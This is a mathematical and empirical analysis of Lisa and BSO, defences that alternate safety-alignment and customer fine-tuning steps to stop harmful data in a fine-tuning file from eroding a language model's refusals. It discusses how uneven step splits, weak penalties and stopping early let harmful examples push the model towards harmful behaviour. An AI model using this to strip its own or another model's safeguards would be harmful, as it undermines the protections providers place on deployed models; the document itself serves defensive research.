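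Huang and colleagues cite a different theoretical result in support of alternating, but it concerns a scheme that avoids long states. In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024) choose between two losses at random before every step. The probability of choosing each loss is its weight in the objective, so the bias is deliberate. They also tried training on whichever loss was further from its optimum. When they compared the losses only every 1,000 steps, the length of one BSO cycle, training oscillated widely and missed the intended balance.

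### Reweighting and failure to converge

Huang and colleagues define convergence as reaching a point where the gradient of f + h is zero. The toy model at 100/900 doesn't meet that definition, but it does settle quickly and reliably into a repeating cycle around the minimum of a different objective. Each cycle multiplies the distance from the settled value by ab, about 0.37, so after 20 cycles the starting point has no visible influence.

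The example also reproduces one of the warning signs, a rising gradient norm. The gradient of f + h is 2w − 1, so a run that starts from the aligned model at w = 0 begins with a gradient norm of 1. The norm falls to zero as w reaches 0.5, then climbs to between 0.70 and 0.88 and stays there. A rising gradient norm can therefore mean that training has passed the minimum of f + h and moved towards the target that the split implies.

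The distinction affects what a provider should try. A run that has not yet converged might benefit from more steps or a lower learning rate. If the split has changed the objective, more steps lead to the same place, and a lower learning rate narrows the swing without moving its centre. Lowering the rate can still help when the split is even. *The Limits and Potentials of Local SGD for Distributed Heterogeneous Learning* (2024) derives the settling point for quadratic losses in federated learning, where a small enough step size restores the correct minimum if all the machines take the same number of steps. With a 100/900 split, a small step size would lead to 0.9 instead.

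Plotting the norm of the weighted sum K1∇f + K2∇h alongside the norm of the unweighted sum ∇f + ∇h could help tell the two cases apart in a real model. If reweighting is the main problem, the weighted norm should keep falling while the unweighted norm does not. Huang and colleagues plot only the unweighted norm.

A language model will not behave exactly like the toy. At 900/100 the toy's gradient norm ends up just as high as at 100/900, whereas Huang and colleagues measured one near zero, probably because the toy's two losses conflict completely while a real model can satisfy most of both datasets at once. AdamW also rescales the gradients, so step counts are only a rough guide to the effective weight of each loss. Large models trained in cycles can also behave in ways that a single parameter cannot. In *Reawakening knowledge* (2024), a model with a billion parameters trained repeatedly on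 100 documents in a fixed order, and its loss on a document began to fall before that document came up again. The effect vanished when the order was random, as it is for the batches within BSO's states.

Reweighting also requires the safety loss to always pull towards one best point. Cao and Borrelli (2026), in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, train controllers for autonomous racing with a block of safety steps after every imitation step. In their setting a range of actions is safe, and the safety steps move an unsafe action towards the nearest safe one and leave safe actions alone. If every weight up to 0.6 were safe in the toy model, 900 such steps would bring the weight close to 0.6 but not below it, so extra safety steps would do the customer little harm. However, their racing experiment did not meet the conditions their analysis assumes. The loss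 on refusals probably falls between the single-point and safe-range cases, because its pull weakens as the model grows confident in refusing but never quite stops.

If reweighting causes most of the problem, the obvious remedy is to weight the short state more heavily. Wang and colleagues do this in federated learning by dividing each device's update by its number of steps. For BSO at 100/900, the equivalent would be a learning rate nine times higher in the alignment state, which is still less than a tenth of the rate that Huang and colleagues use in the alignment stage. In the toy model, this moves the centre of the swing back to 0.5, but the weight now moves between 0.29 and 0.71 in each cycle. A provider that stops after the user state would deploy the model at 0.71 instead of 0.94, without extra steps. Huang and colleagues penalised the movement itself and did not try this rescaling.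 In federated learning, Wang and colleagues found that a penalty of that kind reduces the mismatch without removing it, and slows convergence.

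## Adding a proximal term and choosing its strength

Lisa runs the same loop as BSO but adds a penalty to the loss in each state. This penalty, called the proximal term, grows with the distance between the current weights and the last switching checkpoint. Its strength, ρ, is the only new number a provider has to choose. Huang and colleagues call the method "lazy" because the model moves less in each state than it would without the penalty.

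### The two sub-problems

Write u for the weights at the end of the last user state and v for the weights at the end of the last alignment state. In the alignment state, Lisa takes K1 steps towards the minimum of

f(w) + (ρ/2)‖w − u‖²,

and in the user state it takes K2 steps towards the minimum of

h(w) + (ρ/2)‖w − v‖².

The term ‖w − u‖² is the squared Euclidean distance, the sum of the squared changes in every trained weight. Its gradient, after multiplying by ρ/2, is ρ(w − u). So each update uses the ordinary gradient plus ρ times the displacement from the last checkpoint:

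alignment state: w ← w − η[∇f(w) + ρ(w − u)]

user state: w ← w − η[∇h(w) + ρ(w − v)]

Implementing this requires saving a copy of the trained weights at every switch and adding one term to the loss. When ρ = 0, Lisa is the same as BSO.

The weights equal the checkpoint at the start of a state, so the penalty has no effect on the first step. Its pull toward the checkpoint grows as the weights move away. With unlimited steps, a user state would stop where this pull balances the gradient of the user loss, at a distance of ‖∇h(w)‖/ρ from the checkpoint. At the default 100/900 split, the alignment state usually ends before the weights have moved far, so the penalty mainly restrains the user state.

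### An anchor that moves

The checkpoint anchors the model only until the next switch. The user state starts where the alignment state ended and can move a limited distance from there, and the next alignment state starts where the user state ended. Over 20 cycles, the anchor moves 40 times. The model can therefore end up far from the original aligned model if it moves in short stages and the alignment states don't undo the movement.

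A simpler defence would keep the anchor at the aligned model throughout. Huang and colleagues include this as a baseline called EWC, after elastic weight consolidation, which helps stop a network from forgetting old tasks as it learns new ones. The original method penalises changes to important weights more heavily, but the version they describe uses the plain squared distance to the aligned model and no alignment data during fine-tuning. Averaged over five harmful ratios from 0 to 30%, its accuracy on SST-2 was 18.23%, compared with 94.75% for Lisa. Guessing between "positive" and "negative" would get about half the sentences right, so the model must often have given neither label or systematically the wrong one. EWC was also less safe than Lisa, with an average harmful score of 42.94 against 39.58.

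Some later papers describe Lisa as if its anchor were fixed. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) summarises it as alternation with a pull towards the aligned checkpoint. Lu and colleagues write that it limits the distance between the fine-tuned model and the safe one, and group it with EWC, but the distance constraints they tested were closer to EWC than to Lisa.

But in very short runs, the difference nearly disappears. Lu and colleagues use Lisa's original settings, and their standard runs last about 625 steps. If the alignment steps count towards that total, the first alignment state ends at step 100 and the run stops partway through the first user state. In that case, the anchor moves only once, as a result of 100 training steps on safe examples. Entesari and Fazlyab train for 2,000 steps, which is two cycles. The anchor therefore has little opportunity to move in either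 experiment.

### The one-weight example with a penalty

The toy model from the previous section shows what the penalty does to an uneven split. The alignment loss is again w²/2, the user loss (w − 1)²/2 and the step size 0.001. In an alignment state that starts at u, the penalised loss has its minimum at ρu/(1 + ρ). Each step multiplies the distance to that minimum by r = 1 − 0.001(1 + ρ), so K1 steps take the weight from u to au, where

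a = (ρ + r^K1)/(1 + ρ).

By the same reasoning, the user state multiplies the distance from the weight to 1 by

b = (ρ + r^K2)/(1 + ρ).

Only a and b have changed, so the value at the end of each user state still settles at (1 − b)/(1 − ab). For ρ = 1 at 100/900, r is 0.998, a is 0.909 and b is 0.583, which gives 0.417/0.470, or 0.89.

| ρ | Share of the distance to 0 covered in an alignment state | Share of the distance to 1 covered in a user state | Settled weight after the user state | Weight after 20 cycles from 0 |
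|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5% | 59.4% | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 9.1% | 41.7% | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 7.5% | 16.6% | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 6.1% | 9.1% | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.50 | 0.16 |

The penalty limits how far the weight can move during a state, however many steps the state has. In the user state, the weight can move at most 1/(1 + ρ) of the way to that state's minimum, which is half at ρ = 1 and one eleventh at ρ = 10. At ρ = 10, the 900 user steps reach this limit, while the 100 alignment steps get about two thirds of the way to theirs. Without a penalty, the weight covers about six times as large a fraction of the distance to the minimum in the user state as in the alignment state. At ρ = 10, the fraction is only one and a half times as large, so the weight settles much closer to 0.5, the minimum of f + h.

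The penalty undoes part of the reweighting that an uneven split causes. Huang and colleagues attribute Lisa's benefit to reduced drift, and their plots show less drift, a smaller rise in the alignment loss and a gradient norm that tends to zero when ρ is larger. In the toy model, the gradient norm also ends lower with a larger ρ, at 0.24 for ρ = 10 compared with 0.88 for ρ = 0. So the plots are also consistent with the penalty helping mainly by evening out the influence of the two datasets.

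A larger ρ improves the point where training settles but slows the approach to it, as the last column shows. At ρ = 100, a run of 20 cycles ends at 0.16, and the model would look very safe even though it had not learned most of the customer's task.

The right value of ρ also depends on the length of the cycle, because a short state ends before the penalty has built up. With a 10/90 split and ρ = 10, the toy weight settles at 0.86 instead of 0.62, and raising ρ to about 100 brings it down to 0.61. *Jailbreak to Protect* also used a stronger penalty with that split. A provider that shortens the cycle tenfold will probably need to raise ρ, perhaps by a similar factor.

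### Choosing ρ from the original sweep

The convergence theorem for Lisa requires ρ to exceed a constant L, but Huang and colleagues chose ρ by experiment. They tried seven values on SST-2 with a harmful ratio of 10% and a 100/900 split.

| ρ | Harmful score | Points above the aligned baseline | Accuracy on SST-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.0 | 15.1 | 95.41 |
| 0.01 | 50.0 | 16.1 | 95.87 |
| 0.1 | 47.4 | 13.5 | 96.33 |
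| 0.5 | 41.7 | 7.8 | 95.87 |
| 1 | 40.9 | 7.0 | 95.07 |
| 5 | 37.1 | 3.2 | 94.61 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 2.4 | 94.50 |

Values of ρ up to 0.1 make little or no difference. Most of the benefit appears between 0.1 and 5, and the further gain from 5 to 10 is small enough that it could be due to chance. Undefended fine-tuning ends 17.7 points above the baseline in this setting. Setting ρ to 1 prevents about 60% of that increase, and setting it to 10 prevents about 86%.

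The paper's default is ρ = 1, but on this task a provider would do better with 5 or 10. Raising ρ from 1 to 10 lowers the harmful score by 4.6 points and accuracy by 0.57 points, or five of the 872 test sentences. Over the whole range from 0 to 10, the model loses only eight correct sentences. Accuracy doesn't fall noticeably at any tested value, so the sweep doesn't show where ρ becomes too high for SST-2.

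In a later comparison, Entesari and Fazlyab ran Lisa at ρ = 0.01, which gave no protection in the original sweep. They used different models and training settings, so this value may have had a somewhat different effect. Still, their Lisa results are probably closer to a test of plain alternation, and a provider should not take them as evidence about Lisa with a well-chosen penalty.

### The step split with the penalty

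Huang and colleagues repeated their experiment on dividing the steps, this time with the penalty at its default strength, and added a harder task, GSM8K. The BSO column repeats the scores obtained without the penalty.

| Alignment/user steps | SST-2: harmful score, BSO | SST-2: harmful score, Lisa | SST-2: accuracy, Lisa (%) | GSM8K: harmful score, Lisa | GSM8K: accuracy, Lisa (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
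| 1000/0 | 34.0 | 33.8 | 3.56 | 33.8 | 4.3 |
| 900/100 | 37.3 | 35.3 | 94.61 | 35.5 | 18.7 |
| 700/300 | 42.2 | 37.1 | 94.50 | 35.3 | 18.2 |
| 500/500 | 46.0 | 37.9 | 94.38 | 35.4 | 17.3 |
| 300/700 | 46.4 | 39.6 | 94.72 | 35.5 | 15.3 |
| 100/900 | 48.4 | 40.9 | 95.07 | 34.9 | 14.3 |
| 0/1000 | 51.6 | 32.0 | 86.01 | 34.0 | 4.2 |

On SST-2, the penalty roughly halves the effect of the split on the harmful score. Moving from 900/100 to 100/900 raises the score by 5.6 points with the penalty and 11.1 without it. Lisa at 100/900 scores 40.9, slightly better than BSO with 70% of its steps on alignment data. This is the main practical argument for Lisa, since a provider can get better protection than with BSO while using far fewer steps on alignment data.

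In the bottom row, with no alignment steps, the model has its lowest harmful score, but its accuracy falls to 86.01% on SST-2 and 4.2% on GSM8K. The GSM8K figure is the same, within chance, as that of a model never trained on the task. Huang and colleagues explain that the penalty then holds the model near its initial weights, which requires the anchor to have stayed fixed. If the program had renewed the anchor every 1,000 steps, the model could have moved a little further towards the user data in each cycle, and by the end of the run it would probably have been about as harmful as an undefended one. So without an alignment state, Lisa apparently never switches states and is just fine-tuning with a fixed anchor.

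Lisa also lowers Llama2-7B's accuracy on GSM8K, a loss that doesn't appear on SST-2. Accuracy is 14.3% at the default split, whereas undefended fine-tuning reaches 22.1% in the paper's comparison of models. That comparison lists 17.9% for Lisa, apparently with the same settings, so the loss is roughly a fifth to a third of the problems the model would otherwise solve. The effect also varies by model. Lisa lowered accuracy from 6.6% to 2.4% on Opt-2.7B, an older and smaller model from Meta, but raised it from 24.3% to 28.0% on Mistral-7B.

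The steady fall in GSM8K accuracy as the user state gets longer is harder to explain. Huang and colleagues write that on both tasks more user steps raise accuracy until the alignment state becomes too short, but GSM8K accuracy is highest at 900/100, where most of the training is on safety data. That should not be the best way to learn arithmetic. These runs may have had a fixed number of passes over the user data instead of a fixed number of steps. A run at 900/100 would then contain nine times as many cycles as one at 100/900, giving nine times as many opportunities for the anchor to move. If the total number of steps was the same, the pattern has no obvious cause.

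The two tasks would need different values of ρ. On GSM8K, the harmful score at ρ = 1 is only about a point above the baseline, but accuracy has dropped a lot, so a weaker penalty might be a better compromise. On SST-2, the harmful score is seven points above the baseline and accuracy is almost unchanged, so the penalty could be stronger.

### Which part does the protecting

To separate the two ingredients, Huang and colleagues ran each of them alone, at harmful ratios of 0, 5, 10, 20 and 30%. The averages on SST-2 were:

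| Method | Average harmful score | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended fine-tuning | 48.28 | 95.32 |
| Alternation alone (BSO) | 46.12 | 95.18 |
| Penalty alone | 32.46 | 87.02 |
| Both (Lisa) | 39.58 | 94.75 |

The penalty provides nearly all of the protection. Used alone, it lowers the average harmful score by 15.8 points, while alternation alone lowers it by 2.2. Adding alternation to the penalty raises the harmful score by 7.1 points but recovers 7.7 points of accuracy. So Lisa's alternation, the part that uses the provider's safety data, mostly restores learning of the customer's task.

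The gain in accuracy probably comes from the moving anchor, since safety examples don't teach a model to classify film reviews. Each switch gives the user state a new starting point, from which the model can make further progress on the task. The moving anchor also lets the model learn more from the harmful examples, and the alignment steps undo only some of that. Huang and colleagues did not test training on user data alone, with the penalty and an anchor renewed every 900 steps, which would be a useful further experiment. If that model learned the task as well as one trained with Lisa but was much more harmful, it would mean that the alignment data contributes more to safety than this comparison suggests.

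The penalty-only result also complicates the comparison with EWC. Both methods keep the model close to its initial weights and use no alignment data during fine-tuning, yet the penalty-only run averages 87.02% accuracy and EWC averages 18.23%. Keeping the model close to its initial weights therefore can't by itself explain EWC's poor results. The description of EWC gives the form of its penalty but not its strength. Too strong a penalty would explain the low accuracy, but not why EWC's harmful score is ten points higher than that of the penalty-only run, so the two runs probably differed in some other way as well.

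It also seems to contradict the stress test by Lu and colleagues, in which a model became very harmful while staying close to the aligned one. But Lu and colleagues trained on only harmful examples, whereas at most 30% of the data was harmful here, and their penalty strength was only 0.01. A stronger penalty might have kept the model safe, as it did for Huang and colleagues, but it might also have prevented the model from learning a demanding task.

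### What the penalty acts on under LoRA

The formulas treat w as the model's weights, but LoRA trains only two thin matrices, B and A. Huang and colleagues note that the penalty's overhead depends on the number of trainable parameters, which implies that the penalty covers the adapter and not the full model. So Lisa limits how far B and A move, and only indirectly limits how far their product BA moves.

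The distance that A and B move is different from the distance that their product BA moves. Doubling every entry of B and halving every entry of A leaves BA, and therefore the model's behaviour, unchanged, yet the penalty counts this as a large move. Implementations also usually multiply BA by a constant, α/r, before adding it to the frozen weights. Entesari and Fazlyab set this constant to 4/32, or 0.125, and Lu and colleagues set it to 16/16, or 1. If A stays fixed, B has to move eight times as far under the smaller constant to change the model by the same amount, which makes the squared penalty 64 times as large. A value of ρ copied from one adapter configuration can therefore be far too strong or too weak in another.

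The effect of ρ also depends on the optimiser. AdamW moves each weight by at most roughly the learning rate per step, so at a learning rate of 0.00001 a weight can move about 0.009 in a user state of 900 steps. The penalty therefore adds at most about 0.009 to that weight's gradient at ρ = 1, and about 0.00009 at ρ = 0.01. If the user data keeps pushing the weight in one direction with a larger gradient, the penalty cannot stop it before the state ends. The same ρ has a stronger effect when the learning rate is higher or the state is longer, because the weights can move further.

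### Signs that ρ is too low or too high

When ρ is too low, Lisa behaves like BSO and shows the same warning signs in the alignment loss, gradient norm and drift. A provider can confirm this by repeating the run at ρ = 0. If the harmful scores match, as they did for ρ = 0.01 in the original sweep, the penalty is having no effect.

When ρ is too high, the harmful score stays at the aligned baseline, but the model does not learn the customer's task. The harmful score alone would look excellent, so the provider also has to compare accuracy with that of an undefended run. The problem can be seen earlier in the loss on the user data, which levels off within each user state well above what undefended fine-tuning reaches. At that point the gradients of the user loss and the penalty roughly cancel, and the remaining steps of the state are wasted.

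But low accuracy does not always mean that the penalty is too strong. On GSM8K, with half the data harmful, Entesari and Fazlyab measured accuracy of 29.0% with Lisa and 63.3% with no defense on Qwen 3.5 4B. Lisa raised accuracy from 30.0% to 51.7% on Qwen 3.5 9B and from 35.5% to 42.7% on Llama 3.1 8B. At ρ = 0.01, the penalty is unlikely to explain changes this large in either direction. Each of the three runs per setting used only 200 problems, but the gap on the smaller Qwen model is too wide to be noise. A provider that sees such a drop should first rerun without the penalty, and lower ρ only if accuracy recovers.

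A small increase in strength can also turn a useful penalty into a harmful one. *LEAN* (2026) studies federated fine-tuning with a proximal term that keeps each device near a shared model. On the Birds dataset, where data differed greatly between devices, raising the strength from 0.003 to 0.007 increased accuracy from 25.39% to 27.95%, but raising it to 0.01 reduced accuracy to 2.17%. On the Flowers dataset, where data was more similar across devices, accuracy fell from 95.18% at 0.003 to 91.82% at 0.01 and 5.11% at 0.03. Those strengths don't carry over to Lisa, which adds the penalty in a different kind of loop. But the results suggest raising ρ by a factor of two or less at a time and testing on the hardest task that customers are likely to bring, since accuracy on SST-2 barely fell at settings that reduced it considerably on GSM8K.

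## What the convergence theory guarantees

Huang and colleagues support their experiments with a theorem that guarantees Lisa converges if ρ is larger than a constant L. They take this as the reason the method needs its penalty. But the theorem covers an idealised version of Lisa that trains to completion in every state, and that version usually doesn't converge to a minimum of f + h.

### The theorem

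As before, v stands for the weights at the end of an alignment state and u for the weights at the end of a user state. The theorem relies on a potential function, a single number computed from both checkpoints:

D(v, u) = f(v) + h(u) + (ρ/2)‖v − u‖².

It is low when v fits the alignment data, u fits the user data and the two points lie close together. Huang and colleagues make these assumptions:

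- Both losses are bounded below. Cross-entropy always meets this condition because it is never negative.
- Both losses are L-smooth, which means that moving the weights by a distance d changes either gradient by at most L·d. The constant L therefore limits how sharply the losses can curve.
- D has the Kurdyka-Łojasiewicz (KL) property, which rules out landscapes that are too flat near the point where training settles.
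- Some subsequence of the checkpoints converges, so the run keeps coming back ever closer to one fixed pair of points. This is true whenever the weights stay within a bounded region.
- ρ is greater than L.

In symbols, the KL property requires that near the limit, wherever D is slightly above its limiting value D*,

‖∇D‖ ≥ (D − D*)^θ / (c(1 − θ))

for some positive c and some θ that is at least 0 and less than 1. A larger θ allows a flatter landscape. The function x² has a gradient of size 2|x|, twice the square root of its height, so θ is 1/2. The function x⁴ is flatter around zero. Its gradient is four times its height to the power 3/4, so θ is 3/4.

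The theory guarantees that ‖∇f(v) + ∇h(u)‖ shrinks over T cycles, at a rate that depends on θ. This quantity is the length of the sum of the alignment gradient at v and the user gradient at u.

| θ | Guarantee for the gradient sum |
|---|---|
| 0 | Exactly zero after a finite number of cycles |
| Above 0, up to 1/2 | Eventually, the bound shrinks by a constant factor per cycle (linear convergence) |
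| Between 1/2 and 1 | At most a constant times T^(−1/(4θ − 2)) (sub-linear convergence) |

At θ = 3/4 the bound is proportional to 1/T, so halving it takes twice as many cycles. As θ approaches 1, the bound worsens towards 1/√T. The standard run has only 20 cycles, and the linear rate applies only from some unknown cycle onwards. Huang and colleagues don't estimate c or θ, so a provider can't use the theorem to work out how long to train.

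### How the proof works

If a state reaches the exact minimum of its penalised loss, the gradient of that loss is zero there. For cycle t + 1 this gives two equations:

∇f(vₜ₊₁) + ρ(vₜ₊₁ − uₜ) = 0

∇h(uₜ₊₁) + ρ(uₜ₊₁ − vₜ₊₁) = 0

Adding them cancels vₜ₊₁ from the penalty terms and leaves

∇f(vₜ₊₁) + ∇h(uₜ₊₁) = −ρ(uₜ₊₁ − uₜ).

The length of the gradient sum is ρ times the distance the user checkpoint has moved since the previous cycle, so the proof has to show that this distance shrinks to zero.

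The potential function does that job. The alignment state minimises D over v while u stays fixed, and the user state minimises D over u while v stays fixed, so D never rises. The condition ρ > L puts a number on how much it falls. The penalty curves upward by ρ in every direction and the loss can curve downward by at most L, so the penalised loss curves upward by at least ρ − L. A point at distance d from its minimum is therefore at least ((ρ − L)/2)d² higher than the minimum. Over a full cycle,

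D(vₜ₊₁, uₜ₊₁) ≤ D(vₜ, uₜ) − ((ρ − L)/2)(‖uₜ₊₁ − uₜ‖² + ‖vₜ₊₁ − vₜ‖²).

D is bounded below, so it can't keep falling by a fixed amount. The squared movements must therefore add up to a finite total, so the movements shrink to zero, and so does the gradient sum.

The convergence rates come from the KL property. At the end of a cycle, the gradient of D also has length ρ‖uₜ₊₁ − uₜ‖. If D is still well above D*, the KL property implies that this gradient is large, so the user checkpoint must have moved a long way, which means that D has dropped a lot. Applying this argument to each cycle in turn gives the rates in the table. The published derivation mixes up the indices of neighbouring cycles in places, which affects the constants but not the form of the rates.

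### Do the conditions hold for a language model?

The loss is not smooth for Opt-2.7B, one of the models in the experiments, because it uses the ReLU activation function, whose gradient can jump at zero. Llama2-7B uses smooth functions throughout, but LoRA multiplies two trained matrices, so no single smoothness constant L covers all possible weights. If each matrix had one entry, a and b, a loss such as log(1 + e^(−ab)) would have a curvature of b²/4 in the direction of a at a = 0, which grows without limit as b grows. An L can still exist for a bounded region, which would be enough if the run stayed inside it.

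Even then, a provider wouldn't know the value of L. Huang and colleagues did not measure L for any of their models, so it is unclear whether their default of ρ = 1, or any other value they tried, satisfies ρ > L. Standard numerical methods can estimate the largest curvature of a loss at a given point, but the provider would have to repeat the estimate at many points along the run, and again for each customer, since h changes with the file.

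The convergent subsequence isn't guaranteed either. Cross-entropy can keep falling as the weights grow, as log(1 + e^(−w)) does, so the weights might grow without bound. *Proximal alternating minimization and projection methods for nonconvex problems* (Attouch, Bolte and colleagues, 2008) studies a closely related alternation and proves that the iterates either go to infinity or converge. It also shows that they converge if one of the losses eventually rises in every direction. Adding a small multiple of ‖w‖² to the alignment loss would ensure this.

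The KL property is the least worrying condition. As Attouch and colleagues explain, Łojasiewicz proved in 1963 that every real-analytic function has it, with θ between 1/2 and 1. Functions built from sums, products and exponentials are real-analytic, and so is the loss of a model like Llama2-7B. For such models the finite-time case in the table does not apply, but convergence could be linear or much slower.

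### Training to completion

The most damaging assumption, that each state reaches the exact minimum of its penalised loss, is missing from the formal list. The two gradient equations hold only if it is true. Huang and colleagues describe the equations as intrinsic properties of Lisa that need no formal assumptions, but the real algorithm stops each state after 100 or 900 steps on small random batches.

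This is why K1 and K2 don't appear in the proof. If every state runs to completion, the split between them makes no difference. The theorem therefore can't explain the instability that Huang and colleagues observed at uneven splits, or show that the penalty they added to fix it works.

Stopping early leaves some gradient behind in each state. If e₁ remains after the alignment state and e₂ after the user state, the sum becomes

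∇f(vₜ₊₁) + ∇h(uₜ₊₁) = e₁ + e₂ − ρ(uₜ₊₁ − uₜ).

The last term vanishes once the checkpoints stop moving from one cycle to the next, but e₁ + e₂ can remain, as it does in the one-weight example with alignment loss w²/2 and user loss (w − 1)²/2. Both losses have curvature 1, so L = 1, and ρ = 10 meets every condition on the list. With a step size of 0.001 and a 100/900 split, the weight settles at 0.58 after each alignment state and 0.62 after each user state. The gradient sum is then about 0.2, and further cycles don't reduce it.

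A stronger penalty makes the penalised minimum easier to reach in each state. In the same example, 100 alignment steps cover 18% of the distance at ρ = 1, 67% at ρ = 10 and almost all of it at ρ = 100. So raising ρ brings the real algorithm closer to the one in the theorem, at least when the learning rate is high enough for the steps to cover the distance.

### Two gradients at two different points

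Huang and colleagues conclude that, if every state runs to completion, Lisa reaches a stationary point of f + h, where the gradient of the summed loss is zero. Their reason is that ∇f(v) + ∇h(u) = 0 in the limit. But at a stationary point the two gradients must cancel at the same weights, and here they are taken at different points, v and u.

In the one-weight example, the alignment state takes the weight from u to v = ρu/(1 + ρ), and the user state takes it from v to (1 + ρv)/(1 + ρ). The process settles when a full cycle returns the weight to u. Solving the two equations gives

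v = ρ/(1 + 2ρ) and u = (1 + ρ)/(1 + 2ρ).

At ρ = 1, the alignment checkpoint converges to 1/3 and the user checkpoint to 2/3, as in the earlier case where each state halved the distance to its own minimum. The alignment gradient at 1/3 is 1/3 and the user gradient at 2/3 is −1/3, so they cancel, as the theorem requires. But the gradient of f + h at the user checkpoint is 1/3, not 0.

| ρ | v, exact solves | u, exact solves | Gap | Cycles for u to cover 99% of the way from 0 to its limit | u with 100/900 steps |
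|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 4 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 13 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.05 | 25 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.498 | 0.502 | 0.005 | 232 | 0.50 |

The gap is 1/(1 + 2ρ), so it closes only as ρ grows, but a larger ρ requires more cycles. At ρ = 10, even the idealised algorithm needs more than the standard 20 cycles to get this close to its limit. The last column repeats the settled weights from the earlier example with a real step count. It shows that at moderate ρ, most of the error comes from stopping the states early.

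A weaker guarantee still holds. In the limit, the gradient equations give ∇f(v) = ρ(u − v) = −∇h(u). The gradient of f + h at the user checkpoint u is therefore ∇f(u) − ∇f(v), and by smoothness its length is at most L‖u − v‖ = (L/ρ)‖∇f(v)‖. If ρ is ten times L, the gradient of f + h at the deployed model is at most a tenth as long as the alignment gradient at v. It is zero if ∇f(v) is zero, meaning that v is a stationary point of the alignment loss.

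In the top row of the table, ρ = 0 and Lisa becomes BSO. With exact solves, ∇f(v) and ∇h(u) are both zero after one cycle, so plain alternation meets the theorem's criterion exactly, even though the deployed weight is 1 and fits only the user data. A gradient sum of zero therefore can't show that the penalty has improved anything.

Huang and colleagues nevertheless argue that a large ρ is "necessary" because the upper bound on the gradient sum goes to infinity as ρ falls towards L. But a large upper bound doesn't make the sum itself large. In the one-weight example at ρ = L = 1, the bound is infinite, yet the distance to the limit shrinks fourfold every cycle. Larger penalties don't always improve the guarantee either. If c stays fixed, the bound for linear convergence is tightest at ρ = 2L and gets looser above that.

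The plots of the gradient norm are more useful than the theorem because they track the gradient of f + h at a single set of weights. But the improvement at larger ρ is an experimental result that the theorem doesn't explain.

### What was already known about this kind of alternation

Mathematicians call the exact solution of a penalised problem like Lisa's a proximal step, and they studied alternating proximal steps long before their use in safety. Attouch and colleagues consider minimising f(x) + (ρ/2)‖x − y‖² + g(y), which is the potential function D in different notation. They present it as a relaxation of the harder problem of minimising f + g at a single point. They prove convergence to a critical point of the relaxed function, which is also the accurate description of Lisa's limit.

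Their algorithm also does without the condition ρ > L. Each step includes a second penalty, on moving away from the previous value of the same variable. In Lisa's terms, the alignment state would minimise

f(w) + (ρ/2)‖w − uₜ‖² + (μ/2)‖w − vₜ‖²,

where μ is any positive number, and the user state would have a matching extra term. Staying put is always an option, so the extra penalty alone guarantees that D falls by at least (μ/2) times the squared movement. A provider would have to store another checkpoint. And each state would still have to find an exact minimum, which is harder when ρ is below L because the penalised loss may have several. Attouch and colleagues leave inexact solutions to future research.

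For convex losses, even the extra penalty is unnecessary. Wang and Bauschke (2010) show in *Compositions and Averages of Two Resolvents* that alternating proximal steps converge whenever a limit exists, with no condition linking the strength of the penalty to the curvature. One of their examples uses x² and (x − 1)², which have curvature 2, with a penalty of strength 1, and the iterates still converge to 1/4 and 3/4. The formulas above give the same values for ρ = 1/2, because doubling both losses has the same effect as halving the penalty.

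Wang and Bauschke also collect results on the functions that the limits minimise. In Lisa's case, the user checkpoint minimises the user loss plus a softened copy of the alignment loss, defined at each u as the lowest value of f(v) + (ρ/2)‖v − u‖² over all v. In the one-weight example, softening multiplies the alignment loss by ρ/(1 + ρ), which gives it half the weight of the user loss at ρ = 1 and ten elevenths at ρ = 10. Some bias towards user data remains even if every state runs to completion, because the provider deploys the model after a user state. Deploying it after an alignment state would soften the user loss instead.

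The bias vanishes when a single set of weights minimises both losses. If the losses are also convex, both checkpoints converge to that shared minimum at any ρ. A large language model's loss isn't convex, but the model may come close to fitting both datasets, which would make the gap between the checkpoints less important. Fitting both wouldn't make the model safe, however, because it could refuse every prompt in the alignment data and still reproduce the harmful answers in the customer's file. Neither training loss would measure its response to unseen malicious prompts.

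Federated learning can also miss the stationary point, as *FedSplit* (2020) showed, but its estimates can still be accurate. *A Non-parametric View of FedAvg and FedProx* (2021) simulated 25 devices with 500 examples each. FedProx, which adds a proximal term to each device's loss, failed to reach a stationary point but still achieved a low estimation error. However, those devices were all used to solve one estimation problem, whereas some of a customer's data may directly conflict with the provider's.

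### Why training in sequence forgets

Fernando and colleagues prove results that are closer to what a provider wants, because they concern the loss at a single set of weights and count individual gradient steps. But they use a much simpler model. The losses come from supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and direct preference optimization (DPO). Developers usually run these as separate stages, and the later one can undo the earlier one, just as user data can undo alignment. The goal is to minimise

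λ·f_DPO + (1 − λ)·f_SFT,

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of the preference data.

In their model, the probability of an answer is proportional to exp(θᵀφ), where θ is the vector of trained weights (not the exponent in the KL property) and φ is a fixed list of numbers that describes the prompt and the answer. They assume only that the numbers in φ are bounded. This form matches a language model in which training changes only the output layer, and it makes both losses convex. The theory doesn't cover LoRA on the attention layers, which they use in their experiments with Llama3-8B.

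Sequential training can fail, as shown by a constructed example with one weight θ, one preference pair and one supervised example. Decreasing θ always lowers the preference loss and raises the supervised loss. When the two losses count equally, the combined loss is lowest at θ = −5. A long preference stage pushes θ below −10, where the preference loss flattens out and progress slows. The supervised loss is steep there, so an equally long supervised stage pulls θ back past −5 to 0 or above. The combined loss is then at least 0.25 above its minimum, however long the two stages last.

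The example proves that bad cases exist but doesn't show how common they are. It also depends on two losses that conflict completely, whereas most of a customer's data has little to do with refusing dangerous requests.

### ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT

Fernando and colleagues call random switching ALRIGHT. At each step, it picks preference data with probability λ and supervised data otherwise. On average, each step follows the gradient of the combined loss, so standard theory for noisy gradient descent applies. They prove that after T steps, with a step size proportional to 1/√T, the expected combined loss exceeds its minimum by at most a constant times log T/√T. The value of log T/√T falls from 0.46 at 100 steps to 0.07 at 20,000.

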